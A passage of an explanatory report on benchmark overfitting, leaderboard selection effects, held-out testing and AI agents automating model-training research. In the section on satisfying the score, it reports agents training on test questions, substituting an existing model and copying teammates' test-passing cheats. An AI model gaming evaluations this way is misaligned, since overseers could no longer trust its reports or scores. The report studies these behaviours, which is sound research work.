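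Mania and colleagues give the general rule. If developers choose k models without looking at a test of n questions, the largest error in the models' scores is on the order of √(log k / n). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(k / n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, these errors are about 0.03 and 0.3. If errors in practice came near the larger figure, a popular benchmark would soon be useless.

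Two proposals from 2015 would prevent this by limiting what developers learn from a test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, by Dwork and colleagues, describes a reusable holdout. The developer can look at the training data freely but can query the test set only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares the model's results on the two. If the results are close, the program returns the training result, and if they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test result with random noise added. A developer whose model has not overfitted therefore learns almost nothing about the test questions and can keep using them.

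Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a rule for public competitions such as those on Kaggle: the leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point, an entrant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many models they submit. The developer with the random lists would see only a few new scores and could not tell which of the other lists to reverse. Blum and Hardt proved that, after k submissions scored on n test examples, the error of the leaderboard's best score grows at most like (log(k) / n)^(1/3), whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with √k.

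Both methods require an independent party to keep the test from the developer. A laboratory that runs public benchmarks on its own computers sees every score, and has good reason to want to see small losses as well as large gains.

The danger may also be smaller in practice than in theory. When Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on real submissions to a Kaggle competition, its leaderboard was very close to the ordinary one because the entrants had hardly overfitted.

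### New questions for old tests

The most direct way to find out whether developers have overfitted a test is to write a second one like it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for two image benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave workers the same labelling instructions.

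Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures. But the models kept almost exactly the same order, and the later ones, which their developers had had more opportunity to tune to the old images, lost less than the earlier ones. Both results are evidence against severe overfitting. AlexNet, an early neural network, scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet images and 44.0% on the new ones. The best model on the old images scored 82.9% and 72.2%. The improvement from AlexNet to that model was therefore 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new one.

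Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. This suggests that a benchmark can be a good guide to which model is better even if its scores poorly predict how often a model will be right.

This result does not necessarily apply to language models. ImageNet's competitors mostly trained on the same fixed set of images, which did not include the test images. Developers of language models choose their own training text, which may contain leaked test questions or similar ones.

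Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, therefore repeated the experiment for GSM8K, the benchmark of arithmetic word problems. They hired people to write new problems without help from any language model, and had others check the answers by solving each problem independently. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after these checks and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers. They called this set GSM1k.

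"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" gives more evidence than most papers that its new test, GSM1k, is as hard as the original, GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both tests.

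Some newer models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, by about 8 points in the worst case. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every model size. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. For a single model with an accuracy around 80%, chance could produce a gap of about 3 points in either direction, so a pattern across a whole family is stronger evidence than any one result.

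Zhang and colleagues also found that models with larger drops tended to assign higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions, which suggests they may have partly memorised them. The correlation was about 0.6, so memorisation is probably not the whole explanation. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

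These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, and the best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K by then. The scores that Ettinger and colleagues published with Olmo 3 allow a later comparison, using GSM Symbolic, which rewrites GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. Four pretrained models (Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B) are within 0.7 points of each other on GSM8K. On GSM Symbolic, they range from 56.2 for Qwen to 64.6 for Llama. All four score much lower on GSM Symbolic, but this drop proves little because some of the rewritten problems are also harder. The 8-point spread between the models is more informative, because their GSM8K scores are nearly the same.

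### Private variants on a public leaderboard

A public leaderboard makes selection harder to see, because readers don't know how many models a company tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on LMArena's leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models are ranked there.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified the companies behind anonymous models on Chatbot Arena from January to March 2025. It counted 27 from Meta, all shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. A company could see how each private variant scored and then publish only the one it preferred.

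How much a company gains from this has been disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. A 100-point lead on this scale means winning about 64% of votes, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57%.

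LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that these gains depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, worth less than 2 percentage points in votes. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, the estimates differ so much because LMArena assumed identical variants and so included only luck, while the original simulation also included real differences between variants. The note argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

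Suppose a company tests 27 variants of a model whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the voting adds a standard error of 11 points. The highest-scoring variant will appear to be about 46 points above the average. On average, about 35 of those points are real and 11 are luck. If the 27 variants were identical, the highest-scoring one would still appear to be about 22 points above the average, all of them due to luck.

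The standard error of 11 comes from an experiment on the real leaderboard, in which Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable, as LMArena pointed out. But a company allowed to publish only the higher score still moves up four places without improving its model. The researchers also submitted two different candidates for a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

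LMArena's strongest point is that the part of a score due to luck fades after release, because users keep voting and the new votes weren't used to select the model. In the example, the winner's score would drift down by about 11 points as new votes came in. The other 35 points would remain, because that variant really is better at winning votes.

A model can win more votes without being a better model, as Llama 4 shows. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the company that tested 27 variants then published one that ranked second. The model Meta entered, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customised for human preference and differed from the one that people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the downloadable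 version to the leaderboard. More votes would not have exposed the problem, because the experimental model may have fully deserved its score but was not the model that developers were getting.

Companies can also train on the data they collect from the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of leaderboard data. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

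LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not apply to its leaderboard. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate almost perfectly with the leaderboard's, but that correlation comes from comparing existing models and might not hold for one trained specifically on this kind of request. The experiment is good evidence that a model can improve a great deal on one style of request without improving much elsewhere, but weaker evidence of how many places it would climb on the leaderboard.

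LMArena changed some of its rules after the dispute. It first promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The stricter rules of April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, treat the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. A company that wants a score shortly before releasing a model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version is different.

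These rules deal with luck and substituted models, but they still let companies test as many private variants as Arena has room for and withdraw those they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Without these measures, readers can't tell whether a high score came from one attempt or thirty.

### Tests that the Olmo team left alone

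A developer can guard against selection by keeping some benchmarks out of the cycle. Ettinger and colleagues set aside four for Olmo 3 and did not run them until after the release. The table compares the pretrained Olmo 3 models with their OLMo 2 predecessors on these held-out benchmarks and on the most similar development benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Role | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 32B | Gain at 32B | Gain at 7B |
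|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics average | Development | 53.9 | 61.9 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepMind Math | Held out | 22.0 | 29.6 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Code average | Development | 20.5 | 39.7 | 19.2 | 20.3 |
| LBPP (Python problems) | Held out | 8.2 | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| Science multiple choice | Development | 75.3 | 74.5 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Other multiple choice | Development | 84.2 | 85.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
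| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | Held out | 46.9 | 49.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | Held out | 64.6 | 77.6 | 13.0 | 13.9 |

The gains in mathematics and code remained, at both model sizes, on benchmarks that were not used to select variants. They should have vanished there if they had come from picking lucky variants. The overall pattern is also the same on these held-out benchmarks, with large gains in code and small ones on exam questions. The gains on DeepMind Math and LBPP are mostly smaller than those on the development averages, but the tests differ in difficulty, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable.

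Comparing Olmo with other models is a rough way around that problem. Five rival models in the same table have mathematics averages between 57 and 65, close to the larger Olmo's 61.9. On DeepMind Math they score between 27.6 and 40.7, and Olmo's 29.6 beats only one of them. For code, five rivals have averages within 4 points of Olmo's, and Olmo beats all but one of them on LBPP. There is thus a hint that Olmo's mathematics suits the development tests better than DeepMind Math, but no similar sign for code. Five models are too few to settle the question, and their developers may have used these "held-out" benchmarks themselves.

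A score on a single test can be unrepresentative of a model's overall ability. Gaperon 8B scores 34.1 on DeepMind Math, more than the larger Olmo, but its mathematics average is only 16.9. Something in its training presumably suited that benchmark in particular.

The comparison can't isolate what caused Olmo's gains. The two generations differ in web text, source mixture, midtraining and architecture, and Olmo 3 saw far more worked mathematics and code problems. Training on such problems could also raise scores on the held-out benchmarks, DeepMind Math and LBPP, which test the same kinds of tasks. The held-out scores make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from broader ability and how much from practice on similar questions.

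A held-out benchmark also stops being an independent test once developers use its results to decide what to change. For example, now that the Olmo team has seen its model lag on DeepMind Math, it may look for training text that would raise that score. DeepMind Math would then be a development benchmark for the next model.

### Right once and right every time

Even a score unaffected by chance or leaked test questions can mislead, because an average over single attempts doesn't show how failures are distributed. Suppose one model always answers the same 97% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, while another has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. Both score 97%. If a question counts only when all four of four attempts are correct, the first model still scores 97%, but the second drops to 89%. People who use a model to process thousands of invoices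 would want to know which kind they have.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

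Those five models' scores span about 2 points on single attempts and about 12 on consistency, so the stricter measure can separate models that the usual one can't. The errors also suggest a different priority for developers, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text.

The failure rates don't describe easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Some of those errors were bad luck that a second attempt would not repeat, which is the best-of-many effect in reverse. Those five models may also look slightly worse than others of equal ability, because the questions include their particular weak spots.

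The researchers released only about a fifth of the questions and run the leaderboard on Kaggle. Developers can see what the test is like but can't train on most of it, although they can still tune their next models to the score.

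## When AI agents run the cycle

In the cycle described so far, a person reads the scores and decides what to try next. In 2026, developers increasingly gave that job to AI agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the growth in language models' capabilities in recent years has come mainly from algorithmic progress, which means getting more from the same amount of compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

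Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared two sources of this progress, corpora and training recipes, on a small scale. They took a public training recipe and a public corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better corpora had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

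### One file and one score

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simple automated loop called autoresearch in March 2026. It gives a coding agent a script of about 630 lines that trains a small language model on one graphics processor. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Read the script and the results so far, and propose a change, such as a new learning rate or a different arrangement of layers.
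2. Edit the script and train a model from scratch for five minutes.
3. Measure the model's bits per byte on validation text.
4. Keep the change if the score has improved, and otherwise restore the old script.
5. Go back to step 1.

If d is the current design and d′ the changed one, the rule in step 4 is

new d = d′ if B(w(d′)) − B(w(d)) > ε, otherwise d

where B is the score, with its sign reversed if lower is better. The margin ε, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include in *Beneath the Diff*, their study of such loops, stops the agent from keeping gains too small to distinguish from noise.

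People set the limits within which the agent works. Karpathy's agent receives written instructions and may edit only the training script. It can't install packages or change the code that loads the data and computes the score (techntrek, 2026). The five-minute time limit makes runs comparable, but it also affects which designs win. If the agent doubles the number of layers, the model runs more slowly, so it trains on less text and has to learn more from each token to score better. Because the agent can't change the data, it can search only among recipe changes, the smaller of the two sources of progress in Patel and Han's comparison.

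At this pace, an agent runs about 100 experiments overnight. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent Karpathy left running for two days tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped.

Some of those 20 changes could have been kept by luck. If none of 700 changes had any effect, scores varied at random from run to run, and the agent kept every change that beat the best score so far, it would still keep about six. The first change has a one in two chance of beating the original score, the second a one in three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on, and these chances add up to about six. Requiring a minimum improvement would reduce that number. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger, though still fairly small, model, and it trained 11% faster. The changes were therefore useful as a group, but this test doesn't show which ones helped.

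### Many candidates at once

An agent that keeps only one design can get stuck, because two changes may help together when neither helps alone. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent of the same name, announced in May 2025, which keeps a database of programs instead. Software puts earlier programs from the database into a prompt, and two Gemini models propose new versions. The smaller model supplies many ideas, and the larger one supplies fewer but better ones. Automatic evaluators run and score each new program, and an evolutionary algorithm uses the scores to decide which programs go into later prompts.

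AlphaEvolve found a faster way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This sped up the multiplication routine by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken about a twentieth of the total. The gain carried over to the full training run, probably because a faster routine for the same multiplication doesn't change what the model learns. It is also easy to check that the routine still gives the right product.

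A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Both accounts come from Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve. They give a success rate only for mathematics, not for attempts to speed up model training. Across more than 50 open math problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

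Goals that are harder to write down need more human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. The users supplied a problem statement and a simple starting program, but many requirements became clear to them only after they saw early results.

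### Ten hours to post-train a model

Autoresearch agents start from a working script, but *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could build the whole training procedure themselves. Each of its 28 tasks paired one of four pretrained models, with up to 4 billion weights, with one of seven benchmarks. The agent had internet access and ten hours on an H100 processor to improve the model's score. It had to find or make its own training data and write its own code. It could not train on test questions, change the evaluation software or submit a different model. Another language model checked for violations, and any run that broke the rules received the pretrained model's original score.

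In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma 3 4B's score on HumanEval, a programming test. It began training on about 203,000 examples, but the job timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model scored 28.7%. A last attempt with 30,000 examples reached 37.3%, up from a starting score of zero. The agent had time for only three training runs in its ten hours, so it had to rely on judgement far more than an autoresearch agent with hundreds of trials. It chose between draft models by testing them on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems, nearly the same questions that would decide its final score.

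The best agent at the time was Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives its results averaged over the four models, in percent.

| Model tested | Weighted average | BFCL (function calling) | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, question only | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| Pretrained, with solved examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 22.6 | 7.2 |
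| Post-trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 24.7 | 25.5 | 7.8 |
| Official post-trained version | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 71.5 | 36.2 | 70.2 |

The agent tripled the average score, but adding solved examples to the prompt, without any training, achieved about two thirds of that gain. Pretrained models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and a little fine-tuning fixes the format. Function calling, where the model has to write a correct call to a piece of software, was the only area where the agent's training helped much more than the examples did.

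The most striking single result also came from function calling, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's official version. The agent had to improve only one score, whereas Google wanted a model that could do many things. The result also holds only if the checker missed nothing, because the same agent trained models on the benchmark's evaluation data in several other function-calling runs. The online copy labels that data "train", so the agent may have used it by mistake.

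Newer agents come much closer to the official models. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives results for three of the four models. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score of one of them, Qwen3 4B, from 4.5 to 36.5, compared with 44.8 for the official version. That closes about four fifths of the gap, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed a little over a third across all four models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one at function calling (93.5 to 84.0) but scored far lower in creative writing (13.6 to 49.2).

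Other groups now automate parts of the agent's work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists systems that organise an agent's experiments with data or write new training examples for it. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks and records how agents solve them, so that developers can train the next agents on those records.

### Whether the gains hold in longer runs and on other tests

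In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) extended Karpathy's setup and then used a longer run to test what the agents had found. Each search allowed 100 ten-minute experiments. Agents had to keep the loss below 1.05 bits per byte, rather than lower it as in Karpathy's setup, while reducing one of nine other quantities, such as the number of weights, the training time or the memory the model needs for each request.

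The agents' best searches cut the number of weights from 50 million to 13 million and the training time from 600 seconds to 210. An older automatic method that could only adjust a fixed list of settings got no lower than 26 million weights and 510 seconds. Much of the agents' advantage therefore probably came from being able to rewrite the code.

The researchers gave an agent all the discoveries and asked it to build the best model it could. They trained this model for an hour and compared it with the original design. Its training loss was 2.544, against 2.617 for the original with the same compute. On held-out text it reached 0.911 bits per byte, against 0.930 for a model of the same size. Ideas from ten-minute runs were still useful in the hour-long run. But the agent could revise them first, so this doesn't show that they would have worked unchanged.

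An hour is still very short. The original ten-minute run takes about 10¹⁷ operations, a billionth of the 10²⁶ that Kaplan mentions. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses design changes that help in large runs but do little, or even harm, in small ones. A loop of short runs would discard such a change. Developers can catch a false gain by retesting it at a larger size, but they won't retest an idea the agent has already discarded.

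Gains also shrink on tests that the agent can't see. He and colleagues ran autoresearch-style loops for 500 rounds on four tasks: pretraining, two kinds of fine-tuning, and writing prompts. By round 300, the improvement on the agent's own score was 2.0 to 2.6 times the improvement on separate tests. In the pretraining task, the loss fell by 0.142 nats per token on text like the training text but by only 0.058 on text from other sources. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

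Part of that difference is normal, since any model improves most on the kind of text it trains on. The rest seems to come from how the agent searches. The number of distinct ideas behind its edits fell by 50 to 70% as it kept returning to the few kinds of change that reliably improved the score. A developer who looked only at the code would have missed this, because the edits still changed different lines.

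He and colleagues then made the loop favour neglected kinds of change and reject near-copies of recent ones. Every ten rounds, a separate program compared the agent's score with its score on a hidden test and restored an earlier design if the gap had grown too large. The agent received notice of each rollback but not the hidden score, much as Thresholdout limits what a developer learns from a test set. With these additions, the share of the gain that also appeared on a third set of tests, which nothing in the loop could read, rose by 84% in relative terms. The agent's own score improved about as fast as before, which means that much of the original gap was avoidable.

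Training a model toward a single target can also lower its other abilities, and having several targets does not always prevent this. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents chose training data over five rounds to improve models in several subjects at once, and the researchers then tested the models on benchmarks the agents had never had access to. With Claude Opus 5 as the agent, three of the models gained 0.6 to 13.1 points in medicine but lost 2.4 to 6.7 points in mathematics.

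### Satisfying the score without doing the task

An agent that tries everything the rules permit will sometimes find solutions that nobody would want. In Auto-Research Arena, one search cut the memory a model needs for each request from 33,790 kilobytes to 1 kilobyte, which holds about 500 numbers. The model can therefore keep very little of what it has read, yet it stayed within the limit on bits per byte. The average loss evidently depends too little on distant text for that limit to rule out such a model.

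Agents also broke explicit rules. In one set of PostTrainBench runs, Rank and colleagues found 23 cases in which five agents had trained on test material, and one in which an agent gave up and submitted an existing chat model. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the cases, in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a link between ability and cheating, since the highest-scoring agent also broke the rules most often. But the link is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, less than two points behind, with no violations.

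Some of the violations were close to ordinary practice. One agent looked at which test questions its model had failed and wrote new training examples aimed at those failures. The Olmo team's TinyMATH also consists of new problems modelled on a benchmark, but they are based on the benchmark's practice problems rather than its test questions. People in a development team usually know which of these is allowed, but an agent has only its instructions and can lose track of them in a long session. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to write training data, but did so about four and a half hours later.

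Cheating may also spread between agents that work in teams, as they do in some research systems. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed. When an AI reviewer had rejected almost all of the cheats they saw, 34% of agents still cheated. Rates differed greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing an accepted cheat.

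None of Vaid's agents were building models, so the percentages don't apply to design loops. But design loops share one of the causes of cheating. Of 68 agents working alone who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw no such sentence and had an empty record. An agent in an automated design loop receives much the same message, because a better score is enough to get a change accepted.

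### More ideas than processors to test them

The large laboratories publish little about their own automated research. AP (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026 and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can't check this figure closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

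METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. The argument uses a simple formula:

Rate of progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour, including the work of AI agents. If compute doubles as well, twice the labour is enough. These estimates are rough, but every proposal in a design loop does need a training run to test it. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. As agents make proposals easier to produce, developers have more reason to keep each trial short, and so to rely on small models that may rank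 designs differently from large ones.

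## How competition on benchmarks decides which ideas survive

A team that discards a design after a poor score can return to it later. But if every team in a field compares models on the same few tests, they may all discard the design for the same reason, and the people who know how to improve it will move on to other work. Researchers did not always compare their systems on shared tests, which began as a condition of funding.

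### Contests for defence money

From the early 1960s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded AI research with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on interviews, archives and publication counts, describes programme managers who lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied on how confident a speaker seemed. By the late 1980s the results had fallen so far short of the promises that funding collapsed. Speech recognition had received little funding since 1969, when a senior Bell Labs engineer compared it to schemes for turning water into gasoline.

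In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Every team would have to transcribe the same unfamiliar recordings and share its methods, and the team with the most correct words would win the grant. This combination of a common task, common data and automatic scoring became known as the common task framework. It let a funder judge what its money had achieved without understanding the methods or trusting the researchers.

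Charles Wayne, another programme manager, ran the first contest in 1987. A hidden Markov model, which uses statistics from recorded speech to find the most probable words, narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year the statistical approach won clearly. Linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models, which dated from the 1960s, as "dumb engineering", and the first contest revived interest in them.

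Five years later, some of the funders had the opposite worry. Wayne's *Session 14* summarises a panel of government officials at a 1992 DARPA workshop, where the debate was much the same as the one researchers are having today. One official was uneasy that so many speech groups now used variations on hidden Markov models, and another suspected that the annual evaluations kept them using these models. A visitor said that frequent tests might be encouraging researchers to "hug the shore". A senior researcher replied that playing down evaluation would wreck progress, and that harder problems were a better way to get new ideas. Someone from the government added that people with an unconventional approach still needed a way to show that it helped.

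### From GLUE to its replacements

GLUE (2018), a collection of English comprehension tasks, was the main language understanding benchmark of the late 2010s. Wei argues in *Successful language model evals* that a benchmark usually succeeds when an important paper claims a victory on it, and that BERT did this for GLUE. Nearly every language paper of the period reported results on GLUE or its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Scores on both rose so quickly that researchers could no longer show large gains and stopped using the benchmarks.

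Each of the benchmarks that replaced GLUE became popular through different models or techniques. Gopher and Chinchilla became known for their results on MMLU's exam questions, Minerva for its results on the competition problems in MATH, and Codex for its results on HumanEval's programming tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, became known for improving results on the word problems in GSM8K. The new tests were harder than GLUE and measured different skills. A model that was excellent at recognising paraphrases would have led the field in 2018 but attracted little notice a few years later.

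Which tests researchers adopt depends partly on convenience and publicity. Wei, who built the benchmark MGSM at Google, thinks a test must be easy to run and produce a single headline number. Wei also offers to run new tests on other people's models, because a team whose model does well will promote the test, and recommends winning over managers, who can ask their staff to use it. Wei recalls that researchers stopped measuring summarising and translation because models became good at these tasks faster than anyone could write good tests for them.

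### Saturation across sixty benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many benchmarks have reached the same state as GLUE. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and met other conditions, such as having an up-to-date leaderboard, then added widely cited benchmarks and some that filled gaps. The final set had 60 benchmarks, all text-only.

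They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models score close to its ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with an estimate of the noise on a test of n questions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those 29.

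These counts depend heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth best scores 89%. With the square root, the index is 0.85, which is high. With n, it is 0.005, in the lowest of the study's five categories. When the researchers switched to n as a check, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

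The index also has no separate term for a test's ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models stuck at 30% would count as saturating a test that none of them has mastered. The researchers acknowledge this and call such cases stagnation.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with a high index was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included all the properties, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. The number of questions is a predictor partly because the formula for the index includes it.

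After allowing for age, the study found no significant relation between how saturated a benchmark was and how often it was cited or appeared in developers' reports. The study therefore doesn't show that the tests developers use most saturate first, as one might expect given that developers have tuned their models to them most. Models may simply have improved at most things over the years. Hidden test questions had no visible effect on saturation either, but only four of the benchmarks had them, too few to draw a conclusion. Benchmarks written by experts seemed less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

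### How a winner becomes the default

A high benchmark score affects a paper's chances of acceptance before anyone builds on the work. Koch and Peterson report that the main machine-learning conferences gradually came to require results better than all previous ones instead of theoretical novelty, though such results were not always enough. The safest plan for researchers is therefore to start from the current best model and improve it slightly.

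Ease of use also affects which ideas survive. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho describes the spread of Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells. Over a few meetings, a biologist he worked with went from asking whether they could trust Seurat to saying that nobody would take their results seriously without it. Donoho looked at competing packages and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to rerun and adapt.

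Once a design is the default, every team that uses it looks for better settings, so a new design has to compete with a well-tuned one. Suppose two designs are equally good, in the sense that random settings give both the same average score, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the whole field has tried 1,000 settings for the old design, its best version will score about 6.5 points above the average. A newcomer who can try only ten settings for the new design will reach about 3.1 points above it. The new design will look 3.4 points worse, and a reviewer who compares the two scores can't tell that the gap comes from the number of settings tried.

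Lourie and colleagues found that small models are especially sensitive to their settings, so a small trial can make this worse. Companies that test many private variants on a public leaderboard have a similar advantage over those that enter only one. Even in BabyLM, the 2025 winners on language tasks built on the previous year's winner.

### The case for keeping low-scoring ideas alive

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a field with one dominant way of judging work loses ideas that would have proved valuable later. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it refers to a trait that evolved for one function and later served another. Some jaw bones of mammals' ancestors, for instance, became part of the middle ear. People can find a second use for an idea only if somebody keeps working on it in the meantime, and Lotfi and colleagues think competition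 on benchmarks makes this less likely.

One example is the LSTM, a neural network for sequences. Its inventors published it in 1997, when the field was moving to support vector machines, a different method that did better on the tests of the time. The LSTM later powered voice assistants and helped sustain the research that led to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Another example is attention, which lets a model weigh the relevance of different words. It came out of research on translation, and a system that grew out of that work now predicts the shapes of proteins.

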